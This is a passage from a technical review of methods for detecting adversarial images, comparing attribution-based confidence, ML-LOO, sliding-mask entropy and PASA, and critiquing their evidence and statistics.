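The other comparison is between clean and adversarial images of equal confidence. An adversarial image that barely crossed the decision boundary has a small margin, so masking will easily change its label whatever its attribution map looks like. To separate the effect of the margin from that of the attributions, an experimenter could pair each adversarial image with a clean one that has the same margin and mask the same number of pixels in both. If the gap between clean and adversarial images disappeared, the masking test would only be measuring the margin, which takes less computation to get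 directly from the class scores.

Small margins are most concerning for DeepFool and CW, where they alone could explain the very low survival shares on ImageNet. They are less of a concern for patches, which can produce very confident predictions, as Brown and colleagues' toaster sticker did, although Jha and colleagues do not report the confidence of their own patched images. The patch results are still the paper's best evidence for the idea that a few pixels are responsible for the wrong decision.

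### Attribution-based confidence

Later in 2019, the same eight researchers presented their random-sampling method, the attribution-based confidence (ABC) metric, at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. An image's confidence is the share of its masked samples that keep the label. Features with a higher ratio of attribution to value are more likely to be masked. Computing this confidence requires neither training data nor a second model.

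Jha and colleagues divide each feature's IG attribution by the feature's value because, with a black baseline, the attribution is that value times the average gradient along the path. They take the resulting average gradient as the model's sensitivity to the feature. They drop a second-derivative term in their proof, and a conference reviewer objected that IG was designed to credit features whose local gradient is zero. For example, if F(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the attribution at x = 2 is 1, so the ratio is ½, but the slope is 0 and a small change to x has no effect. Masking x changes it from 2 to 0 and lowers the output by 1, which is consistent with a ratio of ½. In this example, the ratio therefore describes the effect of masking reasonably well, but not the effect of small changes.

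Jha and colleagues tested unfamiliar images as well as attacked ones. They gave a network for MNIST digits pictures of clothing (FashionMNIST) and letters (notMNIST). The confidence was above 0.85 for 70% of the digits, 19% of the clothing pictures and 26% of the letters. A detector that flagged everything at or below 0.85 would therefore catch 81% of the clothing and 74% of the letters, but it would also flag 30% of ordinary digits, close to the false-alarm rate in the earlier ImageNet test. Both the confidence and the network's accuracy fell as they rotated the digits by up to 50 degrees.

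Predictions can change easily under masking even without an attack, as they did for the clothing pictures and the rotated digits. This makes ABC more useful as a general warning that a prediction may be wrong than as a way to detect attacks.

Jha and colleagues tested adversarial images made with FGSM and PGD on MNIST, all four digital attacks on ImageNet, and the same three patches as before. Confidence was low for most of the patched images. They present these results as cumulative curves and don't report AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random adversarial image as more suspicious than a random clean one. A reviewer had asked for a similar number to measure how well low confidence identifies misclassified images, because the curves made it hard to tell which of two methods was better.

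The same reviewer wanted a comparison with Platt scaling, a standard correction that uses held-out data to make a network's predicted probabilities match its accuracy. The researchers added one, but the reviewer remained unconvinced that ABC did better. ABC's main advantage is that it needs no held-out data, but most people who train a network have some anyway. The reviewer also questioned the all-black baseline. In the published comparison of attribution methods, DeepSHAP, which can average over several baselines, separated unfamiliar images from digits slightly better than IG did, and IG did better than plain gradients. Another reviewer warned that an attacker who took the attribution map into account could obtain high confidence for an adversarial image.

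ABC chooses pixels to mask at random, but the probabilities depend on the attributions, so it does not serve as the missing random-mask control. That control would sample every pixel with equal probability.

Others have treated ABC as one component of a larger system. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), which sets out how developers can argue that a system is safe, says ABC has the advantage of needing no recalibration after the network is retrained. But it adds that developers would have to justify assuming that the attributions are accurate, and would probably need a separate monitor for the system's surroundings. Fernandes, Raj and colleagues (2020) applied ABC to fake videos in *Detecting Deepfake Videos Using Attribution-Based Confidence Metric*. Several of them had worked on the original metric, so the study extends that work but doesn't independently check it.

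### Newer networks

No one appears to have published a replication of the 2019 masking experiments on newer networks. The closest independent support on convolutional networks comes from the 2025 sliding-mask experiments, which did not use attributions to place the mask.

The results may not carry over to vision transformers (ViTs), whose architecture is different. A ViT cuts the image into square tiles, often 16 × 16 pixels, and turns each tile into a list of numbers called a token. Attention weights then determine how much each token draws on the others. A 224 × 224 image has 196 such tiles, and 0.4% of its pixels is about 200. Masking that many pixels could affect almost every token if they were scattered, but perhaps only one or two if they were clustered. Sun, Nwodo and colleagues (2024) report in *ViTGuard* that detectors designed for convolutional networks often perform much worse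 on ViTs or cannot be applied to them at all.

The idea that a patch concentrates the evidence seems to hold for ViTs. Chattopadhyay, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *STRAP-ViT*, describe patches that pull the network's attention towards a small, high-contrast region, and argue that the affected tokens differ statistically from the rest. Their defence finds the unusual tokens and scrambles enough of them to cover at least half of the patch. Wu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Protego*, found that attention falls on different regions in normal and adversarial images, and trained a detector on such differences. The detector's AUC exceeded 0.95 for all six attacks they tried. Neither method masks pixels to test whether the predicted label changes.

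*Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (Wang, Xu and Li, 2026) describes a defence closer to Jha and colleagues' procedure, for models that control a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. The defence compares the arm's position according to its joint sensors with its position according to the model's visual features, and treats a large mismatch as a sign of attack. It then ranks the tokens by their contribution to the mismatch and masks the highest-ranked ones step by step until the mismatch falls below a threshold or the masking budget runs out, whereas Jha and colleagues stop when the label changes. The real arm also received high attributions, so Wang and colleagues had to exclude it to avoid masking it along with the adversarial patch.

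Sun and colleagues provide the most useful comparison of masking strategies on a ViT. Their detector hides half of the image tiles, uses a second network to fill them in from the visible ones, and measures how much the classifier's internal representations change. They compared hiding random tiles with hiding the main object on Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset of small photographs. With random masking, the version of the detector that compares attention maps reached an AUC of 0.995 for PGD and 0.942 for CW. With object masking, its AUC fell to 0.855 and 0.746. Random masking also did better for the five other attacks they tested.

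Sun and colleagues explain that random masking leaves parts of both object and background visible, which makes the hidden tiles easier to restore. This restoration step is an important difference from simply blackening pixels. The experiment also used a separate network to outline the object, without using the classifier's attributions. Still, it shows that covering the part of an image that looks most important is not always the best way to expose an attack, which makes the lack of a random-mask control in the 2019 experiments a more serious omission.

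## Occluding one part at a time: leave-one-out scores and sliding windows

Jha and colleagues' test masks many top-ranked pixels together, so it needs an attribution map first. Two other methods need no ranking. They cover one small part of the image at a time and condense the results into a single number. ML-LOO (2020) covers individual colour values and measures how widely the effects vary. Sliding Mask Confidence Entropy (2025) moves a dark square across the image and measures how uncertain the model's predictions are.

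### Leave-one-out scores and their spread

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ML-LOO*, build their detector on the leave-one-out score. If c is the class the network predicts for image x, f(x)_c is the probability it gives that class, and x₍ᵢ₎ is the image with feature i set to zero, then

LOOᵢ(x) = f(x)_c − f(x₍ᵢ₎)_c

The score is negative if masking the feature makes the network more sure of its prediction. A colour image has three features per pixel (red, green and blue), so a 32 × 32 photograph has 3,072 scores, and each one requires a separate run of the network. A 224 × 224 photograph would require 150,528 runs. Hiding the 196 tiles that a vision transformer splits the photograph into, one at a time, would require only 196 runs.

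Yang and colleagues observed that an adversarial image's LOO scores are usually more spread out than those of a natural image. They tried three measures of spread:

- The standard deviation is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean.
- The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median distance from the median.
- The interquartile range (IQR) is the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles.

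The measures can disagree. Suppose two images have only five features each:

| Image | LOO scores | Standard deviation | MAD | IQR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.00, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Adversarial | −0.20, −0.10, 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

One dominant feature gives the clean image the larger standard deviation but does not affect the MAD or the IQR. All three measures worked on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Yang and colleagues chose the IQR, which did slightly better.

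The IQR ignores the highest and lowest quarters of the scores, but Jha and colleagues' test depends on the highest scores. An adversarial patch could therefore dominate a prediction without changing the IQR much. The baseball patch in the 2019 experiments, for example, covered less than 3% of the image. Yang and colleagues did not test patch attacks.

### Why adversarial scores are more spread out

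Yang and colleagues conjecture that attacks push images into an unstable region of the model's decision surface. Part of the effect follows from arithmetic, because leave-one-out scores are differences between probabilities.

With two classes, a network typically converts the margin z into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which is steep near the decision boundary and almost flat far from it. Suppose masking one pixel lowers the margin by 0.5 in a clean image and in an adversarial image. If the clean image has a margin of 6, its probability falls from 0.9975 to 0.9959, giving a LOO score of 0.0016. If the adversarial image has a margin of 0.2, its probability falls from 0.55 to 0.43, giving a LOO score of 0.12. The second score is almost 80 times the first, although masking changed both margins by the same amount.

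The same thing happens to every feature's score, so the IQR is larger for images near the boundary even if the network uses their pixels in the same way. The IQR therefore partly measures the margin, as Jha and colleagues' test may. Yang and colleagues compared their method with three other detectors, but not with a threshold on the predicted class's probability, which needs one run of the network instead of thousands.

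The arithmetic also implies that the IQR should fail on adversarial images that the network classifies confidently. An adversarial image with a margin of 6 would have LOO scores as small as those of the clean image above. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this problem and extend the method to deal with it.

### Hidden layers and a trained classifier

Some adversarial images look almost the same as their originals, but the network assigns them to a different class with high confidence. Yang and colleagues reason that the network's internal representations of the two images must diverge gradually from layer to layer, so the middle layers may still show some uncertainty even when the output does not.

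They therefore also compute LOO scores for neurons inside the network. If fₙ(x) is the activation of neuron n, its LOO score for feature i is fₙ(x) − fₙ(x₍ᵢ₎). This requires no extra runs, because each run on a masked image already produces every neuron's activation.

Each neuron's scores have their own IQR, but these cannot simply be averaged because neurons differ in scale. Yang and colleagues instead fit a logistic regression, which weights each IQR and turns the weighted sum into a probability that the image is adversarial. They call this method ML-LOO, for multi-layer LOO. Unlike the plain IQR, which needs only a threshold, the regression must be trained on adversarial images.

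### Detection rates

In the 2019 preprint of *ML-LOO*, Yang, Chen and colleagues used a small convolutional network for MNIST, and a 20-layer ResNet and a 121-layer DenseNet for both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. For each attack, they made 2,000 adversarial images from test images the network had classified correctly. They trained the detector on half of these images and their originals, and tested it on the other half.

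The six attacks were FGSM, PGD, DeepFool, CW, the Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack (JSMA) and the Boundary Attack. The attack labelled PGD started from the original image rather than a random point, which makes it the same as BIM. JSMA changes only a few pixels, and the Boundary Attack needs only the model's decisions.

On MNIST, ML-LOO's AUC rounded to 1.000 for every attack. The table shows its CIFAR-10 results, including the share of adversarial images it caught at a 1% false-alarm rate.

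| Attack | ResNet: AUC | ResNet: caught | DenseNet: AUC | DenseNet: caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.997 | 82% | 1.000 | 99% |
| PGD (BIM) | 0.999 | 96% | 0.997 | 99% |
| CW | 0.995 | 86% | 0.977 | 33% |
| DeepFool | 0.994 | 89% | 0.976 | 24% |
| Boundary Attack | 0.997 | 92% | 0.980 | 31% |
| JSMA | 0.981 | 46% | 0.964 | 12% |

A detector with a high AUC can still miss most adversarial images at a low false-alarm rate. On DenseNet, the detector's AUC for DeepFool images was 0.976, but it caught only a quarter of them at a false-alarm rate of 1%, compared with 98% at a rate of 10%.

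If 100 of every 10,000 incoming images were DeepFool attacks, the detector for ResNet would catch 89 of them and raise 99 false alarms at a 1% false-positive rate, a precision of 47%. The detector for DenseNet would catch 24 with the same number of false alarms, a precision of 20%. Both precisions are far higher than the 2.1% estimated for Jha and colleagues' test against PGD on ImageNet, but ML-LOO was tested on smaller, simpler images and had been trained on 1,000 examples of the attack.

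Yang and colleagues claim that ML-LOO outperforms existing detectors, which holds for most of their AUC comparisons but not in every setting. The Mahalanobis detector measures how far an image's internal activations lie from those typical of each class. On CIFAR-10 with DenseNet, at a 1% false-alarm rate, it caught more adversarial images than ML-LOO for four of the six attacks, including DeepFool, where it caught 51%.

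The results for CIFAR-100 with DenseNet probably contain a copying error. For all four detectors, the published table lists the same numbers for CW, PGD and FGSM as for JSMA, DeepFool and the Boundary Attack, down to the last decimal. In the CIFAR-100 results with ResNet, which do not have this problem, ML-LOO's AUC ranged from 0.964 to 1.000.

### Attacks unlike the training examples

The training images limit what the regression can learn. To test this on the CIFAR-10 ResNet, Yang and colleagues trained two detectors on attacks of mixed confidence, one on CW images with mixed values of the confidence setting κ and the other on PGD images with mixed perturbation budgets. They then tested each detector on attacks of low, high and mixed confidence.

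| Test images | ML-LOO's AUC | Best AUC among the other three detectors | ML-LOO: caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| CW, low confidence | 0.711 | 0.641 | 12% |
| CW, mixed | 0.840 | 0.649 | 25% |
| CW, high confidence | 0.988 | 0.966 | 87% |
| PGD, low confidence | 0.767 | 0.606 | 9% |
| PGD, mixed | 0.953 | 0.813 | 60% |
| PGD, high confidence | 0.996 | 0.962 | 89% |

ML-LOO did better than the other detectors in every row, so the hidden layers seem to help with confident attacks. But the low-confidence images, which the plain IQR should find easily, became the hardest to detect. This may be because low- and high-confidence images differ from clean ones in different ways, and a single set of weights cannot fit both. A defender who doesn't know how confident the attack will be should expect results closer to these than to the AUC of 0.995 in the main experiment.

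Yang and colleagues also trained a detector on CW images alone and tested it on the other attacks. Its AUC was 0.992 for DeepFool, 0.994 for the Boundary Attack and 0.984 for JSMA, but only 0.879 for PGD and 0.796 for FGSM. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it detected 4% of FGSM images, compared with 82% for the detector trained on FGSM. CW, DeepFool, the Boundary Attack and JSMA are designed to change the image as little as possible, whereas FGSM and PGD make changes up to a fixed limit. The detector therefore seems to have learned to recognise a type of attack rather than adversarial images in general.

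### The 2024 retest

Bhusal and colleagues tested a simpler, unsupervised version called U-LOO as a baseline for their own noise-based detector. U-LOO computes the IQR of an image's attribution map and compares it with a threshold set on clean images. They used 14 attack settings: FGSM, BIM and PGD at four strengths each, a stronger form of PGD called Auto-PGD, and CW. For each setting they drew 1,000 clean and 1,000 adversarial images, and repeated the draw ten times.

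| Dataset and network | Average AUC | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| ImageNet, MobileNet | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.69 |
| ImageNet, ResNet | 0.47 | 0.15 | 0.75 |

U-LOO did no better than guessing on the VGG-16 network, with an average AUC of 0.51. The ImageNet averages are also close to 0.5, but because high scores on some attacks offset low scores on others. Against BIM and CW, the AUC was between 0.11 and 0.19, so the clean images usually had the more spread-out maps. Reversing the rule would raise those results to between 0.81 and 0.89 but push the results for FGSM and PGD below 0.5, so a defender would have to know the attack in advance to choose the right direction.

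U-LOO did somewhat better on data other than images. On network traffic records, where attackers try to make malicious connections look harmless, its AUC was between 0.63 and 0.76.

Bhusal and colleagues changed several parts of ML-LOO at once, so their retest does not refute it. They used IG scores instead of LOO scores, left out the hidden layers, and did not train a regression on examples of the attack. They also tested different networks and attack strengths. They say they chose an unsupervised version to compare it fairly with their own detector, which learns its thresholds from clean images only.

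Switching from LOO to IG could matter a great deal, because LOO scores shrink towards zero as an image moves away from the decision boundary, while completeness prevents IG scores from doing the same. An adversarial image that barely crosses the boundary often has a lower score for its predicted class than a clean image does, so its IG attributions add up to a smaller total and may be less spread out. This could explain why the signal is reversed for CW on ImageNet. It doesn't explain the similar result for BIM, whose images usually end up well past the boundary.

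Yang and colleagues had tried the IQR of IG scores on the CIFAR-10 ResNet, using only the output layer. They found it less effective than the IQR of LOO scores, but still called it competitive against FGSM, CW and JSMA. On their own CIFAR-10 ResNet, Bhusal and colleagues got AUCs of only 0.55 for CW and 0.53 to 0.60 for FGSM. Neither version used hidden layers or regression, so their absence cannot explain the disagreement. Finding the cause would require running both kinds of score on the same network and images, then adding the hidden layers and the regression one at a time.

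### Sliding Mask Confidence Entropy

*Deep learning models are vulnerable, but adversarial examples are even more vulnerable* masks part of the image with a dark square, usually 7 × 7 pixels, instead of masking a single feature. The square slides over the image from left to right and top to bottom, and the network classifies the image at each position. If the square moves one pixel at a time, it has 676 positions in a 32 × 32 image.

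At each position, the method computes the entropy of the predicted probabilities, which measures how uncertain the network is. It then averages the results:

SMCE = (1/n) Σᵢ [−Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log₂ pᵢⱼ]

Here n is the number of positions and pᵢⱼ is the probability of class j when the square is at position i. Entropy is 0 when the network gives one class a probability of 1. Its maximum, reached when every class is equally likely, is log₂ of the number of classes, or about 3.32 for the ten classes of CIFAR-10.

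Suppose there are three classes (cat, dog and bird) and the square has only two positions. At the first position the probabilities are 1, 0 and 0, so the entropy is 0. At the second they are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, so the entropy is 0.25 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5. The SMCE is the average, 0.75. The detector flags an image if its SMCE exceeds a threshold (0.1 by default).

### Results on CIFAR-10

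The main experiments used a ResNet-18 that was 96% accurate on CIFAR-10. The table shows results for a 7 × 7 mask on equal numbers of clean and adversarial images, so guessing would be 50% accurate. The last column is calculated from the reported precision and recall.

| Attack | Detection accuracy | Adversarial images caught (recall) | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA | 96% | 97% | 5% |
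| DeepFool | 90% | 95% | 15% |
| FGSM | 85.5% | 93% | 22% |
| PGD | 76% | 75% | 23% |
| BIM | 62.5% | 81% | 56% |

The method works well against JSMA and DeepFool but poorly against BIM, whose images have an SMCE distribution close to that of clean images. If attacks again make up 1% of incoming images, its precision would be about 16% for JSMA and 1.4% for BIM, so an alarm would barely raise the probability of a BIM attack.

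These results are also optimistic. For each attack, the experimenters tried several thresholds and reported the best result, but a deployed detector has to use one threshold without knowing which attack is coming. With a fixed threshold of 0.1, they report accuracy above 75% for most attacks, but not for BIM or a single-pixel attack. They did not test an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows about the detector and tries to keep the SMCE low.

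Detection got worse with a ResNet-18 that was only 80.8% accurate. Recall on BIM fell from 81% to 13%, but this exaggerates the change, because the best threshold for the weaker network also flagged far fewer clean images (9% instead of 56%). Detection accuracy fell from an already weak 62.5% to an almost useless 52%. High recall can also be misleading. With a ResNet-50 that was 79.1% accurate, the detector caught 94% of BIM images but also flagged 91% of clean ones, so its accuracy was only 51.5%.

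The experimenters attribute better detection to deeper networks because the ResNet-50 did better than the weaker ResNet-18 for most attacks. But VGG-11, which has only 11 layers and 81.3% accuracy, did better than the ResNet-50 for seven of the ten attacks they tested.

They also compare their method with adversarial training, which makes a classifier more robust by training it on attacked images. The retrained classifiers resisted about 47% of PGD attacks, while the detector was 76% accurate. These percentages measure different things, because a retrained classifier has to choose correctly among ten classes, whereas a detector answers a yes-or-no question and would be right half the time by guessing.

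*Deep learning models are vulnerable, but adversarial examples are even more vulnerable* claims to be the first work to show that adversarial images are more sensitive to occlusion than clean ones. However, Jha and colleagues reported a version of that finding in 2019. The newer results support the finding only if SMCE measures sensitivity to occlusion.

### Uncertainty is not the same as instability

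SMCE's formula measures a model's average uncertainty while part of the image is covered, although its stated purpose is to measure how much the model's confidence fluctuates under occlusion. Uncertainty and fluctuation can each occur without the other.

The following four images use the same three classes and two mask positions as before. The last column shows fluctuation, calculated as the entropy of the probabilities averaged over the two positions, minus the SMCE. It is zero when the probabilities are the same at both positions.

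| Image | Probabilities, position 1 | Probabilities, position 2 | SMCE | Fluctuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always sure | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sometimes unsure | 1, 0, 0 | 0.25, 0.5, 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Always unsure | 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Sure, but changes label | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 1 |

The image whose predictions never change has the highest SMCE. The image whose label switches from "cat" to "dog" has an SMCE of zero, so the detector would pass it as clean. But the image would still fail Jha and colleagues' test if they tried the mask that changes its label.

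The default threshold of 0.1 is also very low. The entropy is 0.1 when the network gives one class a probability of 98.7% and another class the remaining 1.3%. An image would exceed the threshold if the network were slightly less confident than that at every position, even if the mask had no effect.

The simplest control is to use the entropy of the unmasked image, which takes one run of the network to compute, as a detector on the same images. If it separates clean from adversarial images as well as SMCE does, occlusion adds nothing. If SMCE does better, the difference shows how much occlusion contributes. A stricter version would compare clean and adversarial images with the same unmasked entropy. The experimenters report neither comparison.

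Their results with the weaker ResNet-18 suggest that ordinary uncertainty plays a large part. They say detection is worse because a less accurate network is less confident even on clean images, which raises the SMCE of clean images until it overlaps with that of adversarial images. They also suggest that some clean images have a high SMCE because the network misclassifies them. Neither explanation requires the mask to change the network's predictions.

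## How much the attribution map changes when the input is perturbed

Jha and colleagues measure how masking affects the prediction, not how it affects the attribution map. Bhusal and colleagues' detector, PASA (prediction and attribution sensitivity analysis), measures how much the map changes, but it uses random noise instead of masking, so its results don't directly show how maps respond to masking.

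### How PASA works

PASA adds Gaussian noise to every pixel, with a standard deviation equal to a fixed share of the image's brightness range: 0.5% for MNIST, 15% for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and 35% for ImageNet. The ImageNet noise is heavy enough to easily change the predicted label, and PASA does not require the label to stay the same.

The network classifies the original image x and its noisy copy x̃, and IG produces a map of each from the same baseline u. PASA then computes two numbers:

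Score change = Σₖ |Zₖ(x̃) − Zₖ(x)|

Attribution shift = Σᵢ |IGᵢ(x̃) − IGᵢ(x)|

Zₖ is the network's score for class k before it converts the scores to probabilities, and IGᵢ is the attribution of pixel i. Bhusal and colleagues set a threshold for each number using 5,000 clean training images. They choose thresholds that would wrongly flag 1%, 5% or 10% of a separate set of clean images.

The PASA paper gives two incompatible rules for the final decision. In the description of the method, PASA rejects an image if either number fails its threshold, but in the description of the experiments, it rejects an image only if both fail. If each threshold alone flags 5% of clean images and the two numbers are independent, the false-alarm rate is 9.75% under the first rule and 0.25% under the second.

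Bhusal and colleagues call PASA unsupervised because its thresholds come from clean images. But they chose the noise level that gave the best detection on a validation set that included adversarial images. One also needs adversarial images to learn which side of a threshold is suspicious, because PASA has to flag large changes on MNIST and small ones on CIFAR-10.

PASA takes fairly little compute, since it needs only two predictions and two attribution maps per image. It took 0.016 seconds per image in their tests, compared with 0.054 seconds for U-LOO, the simplified version of ML-LOO.

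### Does the map move only when the score does?

Bhusal and colleagues argue that the attribution shift is proportional to the change in the score. They start with a one-layer network, F(x) = H(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …), where H is any smooth function. For this network, IG has an exact formula. The attribution of pixel i is F(x) − F(u) multiplied by wᵢ(xᵢ − uᵢ) / Σⱼ wⱼ(xⱼ − uⱼ), which is the pixel's share of the change in the weighted sum.

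Next, they treat the difference between the two maps as roughly equal to a single IG map, with the original image as the baseline and the noisy copy as the input. By the same formula, this map is proportional to F(x̃) − F(x), so they conclude that the difference between the two maps is too.

For a linear score, the difference between the maps is exactly wᵢ(x̃ᵢ − xᵢ) at each pixel, so the approximation is perfect. The conclusion still doesn't follow. Positive and negative differences cancel in the score, but the attribution shift adds up their sizes. The cat-and-dog classifier, which has weights of 5, 2 and −3, gives a simple test:

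| Noise on pixels 1, 2 and 3 | Changes in attribution | Change in score | Attribution shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.01, +0.01, −0.01 | +0.05, +0.02, +0.03 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| +0.01, +0.01, +0.01 | +0.05, +0.02, −0.03 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| +0.01, −0.01, +0.01 | +0.05, −0.02, −0.03 | 0.00 | 0.10 |

The shift is the same every time, although the score change ranges from 0.10 to zero. The shift depends only on the weights and the noise, so a clean image and an adversarial one would have the same shift under the same noise. In a real network, any difference between their shifts must come from nonlinearity or from computing the two maps for different classes.

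The approximation can fail once the score levels off. One example is F(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) with a baseline of (0, 0). The input (1, 1) scores 1, and each feature has an attribution of 0.5. Noise that moves the input to (1.1, 0.9) leaves the score at 1 but changes the attributions to 0.55 and 0.45. The attribution shift is 0.10, but the approximation gives zero.

If the attribution maps for the original and perturbed inputs explain the same score from the same baseline, completeness guarantees that their totals differ by exactly the change in that score. The attribution shift therefore cannot be smaller than the score change, but the map can also change when the score does not.

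### Detection rates

Bhusal and colleagues tested PASA on the same 14 attack settings as U-LOO. They also compared it with other detectors, including MagNet and TWS ("Turning a Weakness into a Strength"). MagNet reconstructs images with a network trained on clean images and flags those with large errors. TWS measures how much noise changes the predicted probabilities.

| Dataset and network | PASA: average AUC | Lowest | Highest | Best average among the other detectors |
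|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.94 (MagNet) |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.97 | 0.79 (MagNet) |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.79 (MagNet) |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.77 (MagNet) |
| ImageNet, MobileNet | 0.87 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.48 (TWS) |
| ImageNet, ResNet | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.98 | 0.47 (U-LOO) |

In their abstract, Bhusal and colleagues claim a 14% lead for PASA on CIFAR-10. This matches the ResNet result, but PASA was only one point ahead of MagNet on VGG-16. PASA's lead on ImageNet is much larger, but MagNet's developers had not tested it on that dataset, so Bhusal and colleagues used the version designed for CIFAR-10, which may have put MagNet at a disadvantage.

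PASA's lowest AUC was 0.37, against BIM at a strength of 8/255 on the ImageNet ResNet. TWS scored 0.81 on the same images. PASA scored 0.97 against PGD at the same strength, although the two attacks are almost the same. In these experiments, PGD took 40 steps from a random starting point and BIM took 10 from the original image. Extending PGD to 100 steps barely changed PASA's AUC (0.96), but Bhusal and colleagues did not test whether the gap came from the random start or from the first 40 steps.

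PASA also did badly against BIM and CW on MNIST, with AUCs between 0.55 and 0.62. Bhusal and colleagues attribute this to the low resolution of the images, which leaves IG with fewer features to score. Low resolution cannot be the whole explanation, because PASA's AUC for PGD on MNIST was 0.98 or higher, and BIM was also hard to detect on the much larger ImageNet photographs.

The detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate varies even more. With thresholds set for 1% false alarms on the ImageNet ResNet, PASA detected 99% of PGD images at 8/255 and 75% of CW images, but only 4% of FGSM images at 8/255. If 1% of incoming images were attacks and the false-alarm rate stayed at 1%, the share of flagged images that were actually attacks would be about 50% for PGD, 43% for CW and 4% for FGSM. Bhusal and colleagues warn that the false-alarm rate in use is unlikely to exactly match the one set on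 the validation images.

All 14 settings limit the largest change to any pixel. When Bhusal and colleagues instead limited the Euclidean length of the perturbation, PASA's AUC for PGD on the CIFAR-10 ResNet was only 0.59, though the other four detectors did worse. Both versions of the attack had a nominal strength of 64/255, but the average distortion was 0.25 for the Euclidean version and 8.5 for the usual one. PASA may therefore depend on attacks making fairly large changes. Bhusal and colleagues also say PASA doesn't work directly on adversarial patches, the attack with the strongest results in Jha and colleagues' experiments.

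On network traffic records, PASA's AUC was between 0.97 and 0.99 for all five types of attack. But the attacks changed the recorded features directly, and Bhusal and colleagues caution that an attacker might not be able to produce real traffic with those features. None of the attacks described so far took PASA into account. An attack that targeted both of PASA's statistics lowered its AUC from 0.98 to 0.69 on the CIFAR-10 ResNet.

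### Which images shift more?

Bhusal and colleagues report that noise changes the scores and attribution maps of adversarial images more than those of clean images on MNIST, but less on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They attribute the smaller changes to adversarial images lying far from the training data.

They also tested each statistic separately, and the results suggest that the direction depends on the attack as well as the dataset. The table shows AUCs for the ImageNet ResNet, with an attack strength of 64/255 for the first three attacks and 0.15 for CW.

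| Attack | Score change alone | Attribution shift alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| PGD | 0.82 | 0.19 | 0.97 |
| BIM | 0.47 | 0.16 | 0.63 |
| CW | 0.77 | 0.37 | 0.94 |

The AUC for the attribution shift is above 0.5 for FGSM but below 0.5 for PGD, so attributions shift more than on clean images under one attack and less under the other. If the detector treats small shifts as suspicious, as the reported reversal implies, then FGSM is the attack with the smaller shifts. A detector with a single cut-off for the shift could not catch both attacks.

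The next table averages the AUCs over the 13 settings in this experiment, which left out the stronger form of PGD.

| Dataset and network | Score change alone | Attribution shift alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 0.45 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| ImageNet, MobileNet | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
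| ImageNet, ResNet | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.78 |

Attribution shift is an excellent signal on the CIFAR-10 ResNet, where it works for all four types of attack and the score change adds nothing on average. Attribution shift adds nothing on MNIST. It is also close to useless by itself on VGG-16, which was trained on the same photographs as the ResNet, so its usefulness depends on the network as well as the data.

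The CIFAR-10 ResNet results are also evidence against the attribution shift being proportional to the score change. For PGD at 8/255, the AUC was 0.13 for the score change and 0.88 for the attribution shift. If the two were proportional, they would rank the images identically and have the same AUC. The test is imperfect because the score change covers every class, while the attribution map explains only one.

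The combined results are hard to interpret because an AUC requires a single score for each image, and Bhusal and colleagues give no formula for combining the two statistics. On the ImageNet ResNet, a weighted sum would have to treat a small attribution shift as evidence of an attack for FGSM and as evidence against one for PGD. A rule that flagged any unusual pair of values could handle both attacks, but Bhusal and colleagues describe one threshold per statistic.

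They also say that the combination consistently beats each statistic alone, but their own results contradict this. For BIM at 8/255 on the CIFAR-10 ResNet, for example, the combination scored 0.77 and the attribution shift alone scored 0.83. Some of the combined results also differ from those in the main experiment by more than the reported variation between samples. For PGD at 8/255 on VGG-16, the AUC is 0.61 in the combined results and 0.74 in the main experiment.

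### Recomputing the map after masking

A network could respond very differently to masking than to noise, which changes every pixel by a random amount. A brief literature search found no study that masks clean and adversarial images, recomputes their attribution maps and compares the changes, though one may exist.

*Adversarial Purification of Information Masking* (2023) comes closest to answering this question. It uses Grad-CAM, which produces a coarse heat map from a network's internal features, to compare a clean image, the same image after a PGD attack, and the attacked image after a defence has tried to remove the attack. The attacked image's map no longer focuses on the object, and the purified image's map looks much like the clean image's map. The comparison is by eye and shows the effect of the defence, not the effect of covering important pixels.

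The missing experiment would not be difficult to run. An experimenter would compute each image's IG map for its predicted class, mask the same number of top-ranked pixels in every image, and recompute the map for the same class. Repeating this with randomly chosen pixels would show whether the ranking matters.

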